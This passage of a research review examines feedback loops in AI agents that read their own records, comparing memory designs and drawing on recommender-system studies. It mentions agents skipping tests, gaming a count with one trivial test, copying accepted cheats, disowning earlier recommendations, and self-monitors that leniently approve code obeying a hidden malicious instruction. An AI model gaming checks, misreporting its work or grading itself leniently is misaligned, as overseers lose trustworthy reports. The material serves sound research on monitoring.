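Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. If every version exactly matches the one two rounds earlier, τ is 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was relatively weak. The researchers describe the cycle in Qwen2.5-72B as particularly strong in both English and Chinese.

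Neighbouring versions differ more than versions two rounds apart, which is better evidence of alternation than a high τ, because a text that stopped changing would also have a τ of 1. With a prompt for more varied wording, for instance, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or between four models, and when they made word choice more random. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Each version also became easier to predict from the one before as the rounds went on.

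The instruction to paraphrase probably contributes to the alternation. A paraphrase is supposed to differ from the text in the context, so a model that strongly favours two wordings will switch between them. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

The result applies more directly to a summariser that keeps rewriting its own last note than to an agent correcting its conduct. The agent has a target, can keep behaving the same way if its record is good, and gets new evidence from each new job. The summariser's wording might alternate between "Tends to skip tests" and "Often leaves out tests" without any change in how the agent works. The agent's conduct would alternate too only if it reacted differently to the two phrases.

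### Cycles in an agent's beliefs

Agents can also return to the same situation repeatedly while working on a task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, built a system in which an agent keeps an explicit list of what it believes about the objects in its task and what it still has to learn or do. They call it belief trapping when an agent keeps acting without making meaningful progress, and they distinguish three patterns. In a static trap the beliefs stay the same, in a cycle they recur, and in drift they change without bringing the agent closer to its current goal.

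To find cycles, the software compares recent beliefs with those one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on, and calculates the share of near matches at each distance. If the highest share is above a threshold and occurs at a distance of more than one step, the software labels the pattern a cycle. Cycles were the most common trap in ALFWorld, the simulator of household tasks, where an agent may keep returning to places it has already searched. In a medical diagnosis test, 78% of the traps were static.

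Trapping lowered the agent's success rate. With Qwen3.7-Plus, success on ALFWorld fell from 88.8% to 73.1% when the researchers removed the component that diagnoses traps and helps the agent escape, though this figure covers all three patterns.

These beliefs describe the world, such as whether a microwave is open, not how the agent has behaved. An agent may search the same cupboard twice because it has lost track or run out of ideas, neither of which is overcorrection.

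### How to detect oscillation in conduct

Two studies come closer to a direct test. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that checks coding agents in live use every five steps and steers them when it detects misbehaviour. It flagged misbehaviour in 15.1% of checks with steering and 18.6% without. Steering therefore helped on average, but averages don't show whether the rate overshot and rebounded.

In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model plays a 50-round quiz in which it states its confidence in each answer and receives a score. It then reads a replay of the quiz, with its running accuracy, average confidence and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT", before answering new questions. Reading the replay reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.31 to 0.28 across four models. But the replay stays fixed while the model answers the new questions, so any overcorrection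 in those answers is never added to it. The replay also concerns confidence, not misconduct.

Researchers could test this directly by running 100 copies of the coding agent through the same batches of jobs. A script would count each copy's skipped tests and show that copy only its own latest rate. Half of the copies, chosen at random, would start with a false record of 60% and the rest with one of 0%. Researchers would track the difference between the two groups' average rates. Harder jobs would affect both groups, so they couldn't make this difference keep changing sign.

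| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcing, b = 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Corrective, b = −0.5 | 60 | −30 | 15 | −7.5 |
| Sustained oscillation, b = −1.2 | 60 | −44 | 44 | −44 |

With 40 jobs per batch, chance would typically move the difference by only one or two percentage points, so the reversals would be visible for several rounds even when b is −0.5. Starting the copies together also makes them swing in the same direction at the same time. Otherwise, half could be at 0% and half at 44% in every round, and the overall average would stay constant.

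A zigzag in one agent's record is poor evidence of oscillation, because a rate that varies purely by chance reverses direction about two times in three. Hardt's method of dividing one change by the previous one can mislead here. It gives a b of about −0.5 when fitted to many series of pure noise, because an unusually high rate is normally followed by a lower one.

A safer test is to correlate each rate's distance from the long-run average with the next round's distance. In a long series, this correlation is about zero for noise and close to b for an affine loop that settles. Repeating the calculation for rounds further apart can catch slower swings from stale records. A six-round cycle, for example, gives a negative correlation at three rounds and a positive one at six. The size of the swings also helps distinguish them from noise. Chance moves a 20% rate by about 6 points in a batch of 40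 jobs, while alternating between 0% and 44% puts every batch 22 points from the average.

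## What do studies of recommender systems show about such loops?

Researchers have studied a similar loop for longer in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, songs or products to show each person. In simulations, the loop usually concentrates choices on fewer items, though some algorithms avoid this. On real platforms, recommendations change what people watch and whom they follow, but experiments have found small effects on opinions, and often none.

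### The recommender loop

A recommender system estimates how likely a person is to choose each item, then shows the items with the highest scores. The person picks some and ignores the rest. The software logs these responses, and developers train the next version on the log.

The log contains responses only to items the system showed. Suppose a music service plays two new songs to ten listeners each, and each song would appeal to 30% of all listeners. By chance, four people like the first song and two like the second. If the service now plays only the song with the higher score, the first song's score drifts from 40% down to its true 30%. That is still above the second song's score, which stays at 20% because nobody hears it again. Further plays correct an overestimate, but an underestimated song may never get them. Early luck therefore decides the outcome, as in the Pólya urn, even though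 every entry in the log is true.

### When exposure changes a person's interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues formally described a loop that changes the user's interests as well as the system's log in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They distinguish an echo chamber, where repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest in an item, from a filter bubble, where the system shows the user a limited selection of items.

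In their model, a number μₜ(a) represents a person's interest in item a at step t. It is positive if the person likes the item and negative if not. In their simulations, the probability of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. A click raises the interest by an amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change each time the system shows the item is therefore

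δ × (2 × click probability − 1)

If δ is positive, this is zero at an interest of 0, about 0.46δ at 1, 0.91δ at 3 and −0.46δ at −1. An interest of 0 is a tipping point because any deviation from it tends to grow, as with the 20% skip rate for the coding agent with b = 1.2.

Jiang and colleagues call a person's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Let ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ be the overall distance between the current and starting interests. With probability 1,

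- **weak degeneracy** means that this distance eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again afterwards
- **strong degeneracy** means that it grows without limit and does not come back

For a single item that the system keeps showing, weak degeneracy requires little more than that interest in the item has some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain level and some chance of falling whenever it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that extreme interest levels become more extreme by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

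Weak degeneracy is a loose standard, because even an interest that nearly always heads back towards zero can meet it. In unlimited time, a long enough run of chance clicks will take such an interest past any level. The simulations include interests of this kind. With δ drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, about half of the items had a negative δ, so a click lowered the interest, as when someone tires of a song. The paper's condition for strong degeneracy holds only for items with a positive δ, and interest in the others hovers around zero, although the paper states that interest in every item runs to an extreme.

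A simpler version without chance has the same form as the coding agent's affine loop, and interests settle under the same condition on b.

### Why accuracy can speed up the loop

An accurate recommender system identifies the items a person likes most and keeps showing them. The person usually clicks, which strengthens those interests. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system with perfectly accurate estimates of current interests makes them degenerate fastest, provided the fastest-growing interests have already reached the top of its list.

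In the simulations, adding a little random noise to perfectly accurate scores made interests degenerate faster, because the noise sometimes led the system to an item with a larger δ. Adding more noise slowed the process down.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A system that ranked items by the user's true current interest in them drove interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn from clicks. One of these, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws. The other, an upper confidence bound method, gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown and tries every new item at least once. All three soon narrowed to about five items. Interests still drifted when items were chosen at random, but by far the most slowly, because each item appeared in only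 one step out of 20 on average.

Continuing random exploration slows the loop by spreading exposure over more items. Stopping the loop requires a limit on how often the system shows each item, which in turn requires a steady supply of new items. If the system shows five items per step, it fills 50,000 places in 10,000 steps. To show no item more than ten times, it needs at least 5,000 items, or an average of one new item every two steps. If new items arrive ever more slowly, some item must eventually exceed any limit.

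Even when the pool grew by five items at every step, the system with perfect knowledge still drove interests to extremes, because it kept recommending the same top-ranked items. Thompson sampling no longer did so at that rate of growth. Random choice and the upper confidence bound method seemed to avoid extremes even when new items arrived more and more slowly, but the runs lasted only 10,000 steps, and the counting argument implies that growth that keeps slowing can only delay the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested these remedies only on simulated people who followed a rule the researchers had chosen.

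### When tastes stay the same

The loop can narrow behaviour even if nobody's tastes change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 people with fixed tastes. In each round, every person chose one item they had not chosen before, influenced by their preferences and the item's place in the recommended list. The simulation gave each item a true value for each person, so the researchers could compare four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one that ranked items by that value.

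They used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two people's choices were. The index is the number of items both people chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people each chose 50 items, 20 of them in common, the index is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, people's choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then returned to its level. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, people's choices kept becoming more alike, with no matching gain in the value of the chosen items.

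People who got less value also tended to be more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop pushes some people into choices that suit them badly, but the correlation doesn't establish that.

The loop arises because the log reflects both people's tastes and what the recommender showed them. Someone may choose a film because they wanted to see it or because it was at the top of the list, and retraining treats both choices as evidence of taste. Testing a new recommender on such a log also favours designs that resemble the recommender that produced the log. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record what the recommender was doing alongside what people chose, so that analysts can later try to separate its influence from people's tastes.

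### Simulated shoppers

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. After the first six months of data, it replaces the real choices with simulated ones for two years. Each simulated customer buys as many items each day as the real customer did, and the software retrains the recommender every month.

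An adoption rate determined how often customers followed the recommendations. At a rate of 0.2, they chose about one purchase in five from a list of 20 recommended categories and the rest on their own, mostly from categories that were popular overall or that they had bought before.

The table shows the two recommenders that differed most. The first row gives their accuracy in predicting real purchases before the simulation began, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rows show approximately how the results after two years changed as adoption rose from none to full. Unevenness is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally across categories and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one.

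| | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real purchases | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Unevenness within each customer's purchases | −11% | −35% |
| Unevenness of all purchases together | +28% | Little change |
| Similarity between customers | +110% | −33% |

LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so at full adoption all other categories stopped selling. Every recommender except NeuMF concentrated total purchases as adoption rose. MultiVAE also made customers much more alike, BPR and SpectralCF did so to a lesser degree, and ItemKNN made them slightly less alike.

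NeuMF was the most accurate of the recommenders, so accuracy doesn't always lead to concentration. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, because their argument is about a system that always shows a person's few favourite items, whereas the simulated customers picked from a list of 20, with some randomness.

The greater variety in each customer's purchases was partly an artefact of the comparison. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on music listening from the website Last.fm. At the end of two simulated years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied histories, as before. But at any given level of reliance, each person's consumption became steadily less varied over time.

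This happened at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. Customers favoured popular items and items they had bought before, so their own choices already formed a loop. Longer histories may also look less varied on this measure. Someone who has bought ten things once each has a perfectly even record, and any repeat purchase makes it less even.

Total purchases also became more concentrated over time, but the increase slowed, which suggests that the loop was levelling off. The final concentration depended on the recommender and the market. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases ended at 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the adoption rate made much less difference, and similarity between listeners rose by at most about 15%.

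### Experiments and audits on real platforms

Some field evidence from retail supports the simulated pattern. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) in an online shop, where recommendations broadened what individual customers bought but concentrated sales overall.

Most of the recent experiments concern politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage on an imitation of YouTube, then chose up to four more. Some saw balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. Others saw slanted recommendations, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other side.

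Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos that participants watched from their own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Clicking at random would have produced a rise of about 12 points. Opinions barely changed, with only two statistically reliable effects, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth study, videos that became steadily more extreme changed opinions no more than videos that stayed at the same level.

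These sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations did not use a participant's viewing history. The studies therefore measured the immediate response to slanted recommendations and did not test what happens when a system learns from someone's choices for months.

An audit of YouTube itself included that learning. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots, programs that watch videos through ordinary accounts. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. These three bots watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's, especially when that person watched a lot of far-right content.

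On average, YouTube's recommendations pulled heavy partisan viewers towards the centre. But the comparison doesn't isolate the viewers' own tastes, because earlier recommendations may have influenced the viewing histories that the bots copied. The results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long a far-right viewing history affects YouTube's recommendations. After a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video returned to normal within about 30 videos, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage took longer, especially after a longer far-right history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90. The type of record an agent keeps can make a similar difference, since an early habit disappears sooner from a summary of the latest batch than from a running average.

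An experiment on the social network X provides stronger evidence of lasting influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they followed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on those views.

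The researchers attribute this to people still following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Users who switched to it followed more conservative activists, and the share of conservative accounts in even their chronological feed was then 9 percentage points larger. The list of followed accounts is a record that can preserve the algorithm's influence after someone turns it off, as leftover notes did for Tallam's agent.

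The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry. A general tilt in the feed, rather than a self-reinforcing loop, could have caused the shift, because X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts for Democrats as well as Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

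*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that, immediately after reading posts Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement, people felt better about their own political side and worse about the other than after reading chronological posts. The paper notes that a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on affective polarisation over a longer period. But that experiment could not capture a wider loop, in which ranking changes what people choose to post.

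Small effects on opinion give little support to the idea, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues, that each exposure pushes a person's interests further in the same direction. They don't refute the simulations of shopping, which measured purchases over two years.

### From users to agents

None of these studies tested an agent that reads its own notes, so we can only infer how their findings apply to agents. The problem of selective logging carries over most directly because it doesn't depend on who makes the choices. If the coding agent stops running tests after small edits, its log will contain no test results for those edits, and therefore little evidence of the bugs it missed. An agent that abandons a good tool after two unlucky failures will never record the successes that would have shown the tool was good, just as the music service never got evidence that its second song was as good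 as the first.

Popularity effects depend on how the agent's memory ranks its records. If it ranks frequently used records higher, a record near the top will gain more uses and rise further, as popular categories did with LightGCN. Ranking only by similarity to the task, as in some of the tests by Chen and colleagues, doesn't create this feedback. Many agents sharing one memory would be the closest match to the shopping simulations, and one agent's habits could then spread to the others.

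An agent's log also mixes its own tendencies with the influence of what it read. If the coding agent skips tests in 30% of jobs, a developer can't tell from the log alone how often it would have skipped them without last month's summary in its context. This comparison is easier to make for an agent than for a person. The developer can restore the code to its earlier state and rerun the same job with a different summary, or run the tests that the agent skipped. A shop can't return a customer to an earlier point in time and show them a different list, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed bots to approximate such a test.

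An agent with fixed weights resembles the simulated people in Chaney and colleagues' study, whose choices changed while their tastes stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues' model, in which exposure changes the person, fits better when developers retrain the agent's weights on its logs. Erasing every note and log returns an agent with fixed weights to its starting state, whereas people keep their memories when a feed changes.

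People also have tastes and lives that a recommender doesn't control. These give the loop a steady input from outside, like the constant a in the coding agent's equation. They don't always moderate behaviour, since the heavy partisan viewers on YouTube chose more extreme videos than the recommender offered them.

An agent's training, its instructions and the results of its actions can play the same role, as training did for the models asked about real capital cities. But they help only partly with a record of conduct. The coding agent can learn from its training and instructions that it should run its tests, but not how often it has skipped them. If its summary gives the wrong rate, the agent needs the original logs or an outside check to discover the error.

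## Which designs for self-monitoring agents keep the loop under control?

Keeping a log that only a separate reviewer reads gives the most control, because the record never re-enters the agent's context, but the agent also learns nothing from it. If an agent has to read its own record, the safest choice is probably a scoreboard that a script computes from the raw logs. Lessons, past cases and self-descriptions are riskier when the agent both writes and grades them. Checking them against outside evidence helps much more than using a stronger grader.

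No published experiment seems to have compared all five designs on one task, so this ranking combines results from different tests. The table shows how each design would work for the coding agent.

| Design | Who writes | Who grades | What can be deleted | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | The agent | Usually the agent | Older lessons | Test results, if the agent ran any |
| Scored case bank | Software, which stores each job | The agent | Nothing, in the version tested | None, unless designers add checks |
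| Editable self-description | The agent | Nobody | Any line the agent chooses | Users' comments |
| Scoreboard | A script | The same script | Older batches | Commands and results in the raw logs |
| Reviewer's log | Software | The reviewer | Nothing, by the agent | Raw logs, and tests the reviewer reruns |

### Lessons the agent writes for itself

With a design like Reflexion, the coding agent might finish a job and write itself the lesson "Run the full test suite before reporting". Lessons like this often help at first, but if the agent keeps rewriting them, its performance tends to peak and then decline.

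Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested memory rewriting under favourable conditions. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model write lessons from the correct solutions. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to just over half within ten rounds when it revised its lessons after every puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote them from all the solutions at once.

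Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, because some of those successes may have been luck. The researchers also ran the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least some of the time. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten, so most of the drop came from repeated rewriting.

Four agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories also improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 10 percentage points lower than they did without memory. GLM 5.2 was back to its score without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its own.

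Agents that could choose to keep their original solutions mostly did so, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. Switching lessons off entirely worked about as well as giving agents the choice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw logs keep piling up and are harder to combine into a method for new problems.

Better instructions for writing lessons help too. In Nakayashiki's test, allowing the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change prevented most of the bad choices. But neither of the two alternative instructions met the study's preset standard for reducing harm in every model that had shown it.

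The coding agent would probably improve at first and then collect some bad rules that are hard to remove. The evidence for such a decline comes from puzzles and other tasks with right answers, and the pattern might be different for lessons about conduct.

### A scored bank of past cases

In a case bank, the software stores each job with the agent's own verdict on it, and the agent reads the most similar cases before starting a new job. Errors should level off when the jobs vary, as they did for the SQL agent, but could become entrenched when the agent keeps getting the same question, as they did for the invented companies. Experiments directly support both outcomes, but only for queries and facts.

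One possible remedy is a stronger grader. Asadolahi and colleagues tested several on 300 factual answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's grades for its own answers had a correlation of only 0.22 with whether they were correct (1 would be perfect). Each stronger grader checked the answers, software lowered the model's grades for any that grader rejected, and the researchers measured the correlation again.

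| Verifier | Its verdicts' correlation with the truth | Its errors' correlation with the agent's errors | New grades' correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to find fault | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
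| Retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The panel did no better than its best member because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, so averaging cancelled little of the error. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best possible weighting of their votes, which required knowing the true answers, had a correlation of only 0.42 with those answers.

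The verifier that looked up outside documents did far better. It had information that Haiku had not used, so it was less likely to repeat Haiku's mistakes.

### The correlation condition

A short formula shows why shared errors matter. Let g be the agent's grading error on a record, meaning its grade minus the correct one, and let v be the verifier's error. The verifier's error splits into a part that follows the agent's and a part η that is unrelated to it:

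v = βg + η

If the software moves each grade a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's verdict, the variance of the remaining error is

(1 − α(1 − β))² Var(g) + α² Var(η)

Suppose Var(g) is 1, Var(η) is 0.2, and the software moves each grade halfway to the verifier's grade. A verifier with β = 0 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.30. One with β = 0.8 reduces it only to 0.86, because it mostly repeats the agent's errors. If β is 1 or more, no correction of this kind can reduce the variance.

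Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that a useful verifier must both track the truth and make errors unrelated to the agent's. But under their formula, a small enough correction helps whenever β is below 1, which is a weaker condition. Unrelated errors alone aren't enough. Asking the same model repeatedly gave almost uncorrelated errors, but its verdicts had so little to do with the truth that the grades barely improved. Retrieved evidence was the only verifier that did well on both measures. It beat the GPT judges on both, so we can't tell from that comparison which measure mattered more. Factual questions are also a favourable case, because someone can look up the answer.

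### What outside checks added in practice

Because the SQL agent can't look up the right query, the software checked its records for three easily checked signs of trouble. It flagged a record if the query failed or gave different results when run twice, if the query returned nothing for a question that should have an answer, or if it searched for a name that was not in the question. Such a name suggests that the agent copied it from an old case.

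These checks missed many errors, but 90% of the 649 records they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all records. This precision matters more than catching every error. If marking down a wrong record gains G on average and marking down a good one loses H, the checks help when more than H ÷ (G + H) of the flagged records are wrong. If G and H are equal, more than half must be wrong.

| Agent | Correct queries |
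|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 54.0% |
| The same memory, with flagged records marked as untrusted | 56.9% |

Memory alone added 1.6 percentage points, and the checks added another 2.9 without deleting anything or calling a model again. The extra gain from the checks was 1.9 points with the tasks in one order and 3.9 in another. Its size is uncertain because only two orders were tested, but the plausible range was above zero in both.

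The coding agent's equivalent is a script that searches the log for a test command before the software stores a job as a success. This would keep a job in which the agent skipped the tests from becoming an example for it to copy.

### Early checks, majority filters and source labels

When only a few checks are possible, their timing matters. Chen and colleagues tested this with the invented companies, starting from stores in which nine of the ten records were false. In a fixed number of the 150 steps, the software made a check by storing the true figure, whatever the agent would have answered. The table shows how many runs ended with a mostly false store. Without checks, 47% did.

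| Number of checks | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Early checks work better because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten records, nine of them false, cuts the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 true records to a store of 145 that is also 90% false cuts the share only to about 82%.

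Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, and the baseline runs happened to turn out better than usual. In a set of 220 runs without checks, 79% ended mostly false. Testing the three schedules with 220 runs each gave the same order but smaller differences. With 45 checks, the final false share was 59% of the highest possible level when the checks came first, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came last.

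The advantage of early checks depends on the software keeping every record. If the coding agent's summary covers only its latest batch, an early check soon drops out of it, so regular checks make more sense. Early checking also requires developers to spend resources before they know which records will cause trouble.

A majority filter stored an agent's answer only if the answer agreed with most of the records the agent had just read. All five models did at least as well with the filter as without it when the store began mostly true, but worse when it began mostly false, because the filter then kept errors and rejected corrections. On seven new topics, three models' stores ended 73%, 75% and 93% false without the filter, and over 99% false with it. The test didn't cover the more elaborate filters that real systems often use.

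Labels showing where each record came from did not reliably help either. In one model they cut the chance of repeating a false claim from 80% to 22%, and in another they raised it from 31% to 58%. When the researchers varied how well the labels matched the truth, accurate labels gave the best results and misleading ones the worst, with random labels closer to the misleading ones. But in a later test with partly accurate labels, random labels did worse than partly misleading ones in every model, so results don't improve steadily as labels become more accurate.

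For the coding agent, "The log contains a passing test run" would be a more useful label than "Written by the agent", which would be little help in judging whether the record is right.

### A self-description the agent may edit

The coding agent might keep a short description of itself, such as "I work quickly and test large changes", and revise it after each job. Nobody grades the description, and it can shape every job that follows. Lock-in seems more likely with this design than with the others, but the evidence is also the weakest.

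In Tallam's experiment, changing the agent's description produced the full shift towards decisive answers before the agent had accumulated any notes. Restoring the original description while keeping the notes left most of the shift in place. The agent then matched its own description poorly, scoring 3.6 for agreement, compared with 7.0 before the change.

However, the agent may have had a good reason to keep following its notes, because users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence while it was collecting them. No comparison agent received the same requests under the old description, so some of the lasting shift could come from following users' wishes. Tallam also changed the description directly instead of letting the agent revise it, so the experiment did not test the full loop.

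A developer can keep old versions of the agent's description of itself and require a person to approve each edit. This makes changes easy to see and reverse, but the agent adapts to a user more slowly. Reversing an edit also doesn't undo its effect on other notes, which the developer would have to restore to the same date.

### Should an agent identify with its past?

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argues that an agent should treat its records as its own experience. It distinguishes the model, which may change or start each conversation afresh, from the agent, which also includes memory, instructions and tools. An agent that regards its record as someone else's may ignore what it has learned, drop its commitments and disown its mistakes.

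Letta wrote 17 principles of this kind and tested whether models held to them under pressure. A second model played a user who spent up to 20 turns trying to talk the agent out of a principle. In one case, the user asked the agent to stop using the stored history of their past work, claiming that the agent's general knowledge was a better guide to it. Claude Opus refused, pointing out that the history held papers and conclusions they had already checked together. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed to stop using it.

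Another agent, under pressure, denied having made an earlier recommendation and attributed it to "a prior process". A coding agent that explained its skipped tests the same way might see no reason to change.

Instructions that stressed continuity helped every model, but long conversations could still weaken the effect. Nearly all the models described themselves as ending with the conversation, even though they had a stored record of their past.

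The test measures whether agents defend a view of themselves, not whether agents that do so make better decisions or repeat fewer errors. Letta also has a commercial interest in the answer.

One of its principles requires an agent's words and actions to be consistent with the identity it has built through experience, which could strengthen a bad loop. In *History Anchors*, a similar request usually led the strongest models to continue a harmful history.

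The opposing argument is that agents should discard guidance that a model has inferred from its records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* found that agents did better when the software deleted such guidance after each task, and Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting damages it. But without stored guidance, an agent has to spend computing time working out the same lesson again for each task, and it may lose a good rule.

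The two positions are compatible if the agent keeps a record of events but not the inferences it draws about itself from them. It can then take responsibility for its past without treating it as a model for the next job. For example, it can accept that it skipped the tests in 12 of its last 40 jobs, and that it promised a user it would run them, without concluding that it is the kind of agent that skips tests. Letta itself wants agents to revise how they understand themselves.

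### A scoreboard of its own conduct

A scoreboard gives the agent a count, such as "Skipped tests in 12 of the last 40 jobs", with no explanation or advice. A script can check the count against the logs, so this design avoids lenient self-grading and drifting summaries.

The rate should settle at one level if b stays between −1 and 1 at every recorded rate. b seems likely to stay in that range for models that respond as weakly as those La Cava and Tagarelli tested, but this is less certain for the models that copied an accepted cheat almost every time. The theory fits this design better than any other design, but no study has tested it directly over many rounds.

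Showing an agent an accurate score of its past behaviour can also make it behave worse. Suppose an agent skips 10% of tests when its record is clean, and its skip rate changes by b percentage points for each percentage point of skipping on its record. The rate settles at 20% if b = 0.5 and at about 7% if b = −0.5. Developers should therefore measure b before they show an agent its score, and leave the score out if b is positive.

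Recording exactly how often the agent runs tests should help, because it avoids the sudden change that can occur when a summary switches from "Usually runs tests" to "Tends to skip tests". Asking the agent in its prompt to follow its instructions instead of its usual way of working should also help. The agent keeps its stored lessons, but its style may vary more from one job to the next.

The agent may also learn little from a bare count, because it doesn't show why the tests were skipped or how to do better. The count can mislead too if the script checks only for a test command, because an agent could run one trivial test and get a perfect score, much as Composer avoided penalties by asking questions.

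### A log that only a reviewer reads

If the coding agent never reads the log, b is zero for that route, and a bad week has no effect on the next one through the log. The skip rate then depends on the agent's training, its instructions and the jobs. This prediction follows from the design, so it needs less experimental support than the others. Behaviour can still carry over within a conversation, and earlier code or notes can still influence later jobs.

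The reviewer should work in a separate context from the agent it reviews. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the quality or risk of code and other actions. The models rated an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

The effect was strongest for bad work. In a new conversation, ratings almost perfectly separated code that passed its tests from code that failed. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when models wrote code and then rated it in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. In another setting, this leniency made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction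 hidden in the files.

Longer thinking did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect, so where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than being told who wrote it. This suggests that an agent can acknowledge a log as its own without grading it leniently.

The bias was much weaker for code from other models. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions.

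A fresh context removes this source of leniency, but the reviewer may still share the agent's blind spots. The results from Asadolahi and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer evidence, such as the test output, or letting it rerun the tests, before trying a stronger model or a panel of reviewers.

This design slows learning, because the agent can repeat the same mistake until someone acts on the reviewer's findings. If the reviewer sends corrections back to the agent, the loop returns. Old findings could then cause the same swings as stale summaries, so the reviewer should report quickly and describe specific, checked events.

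### Resets, expiry and other ways to weaken the loop

A reset, which clears the record, has a lasting effect only if the loop has another stable state. Suppose the coding agent treats an empty record like one with no skipped tests. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a reset cuts its skip rate from 20% to 10%, but the rate then climbs back towards 20%, through 15% and 17.5%. If the agent instead skips 5% of tests when its recorded rate is below 15% and 25% when the recorded rate is above that, a reset can move it permanently from 25% to 5%.

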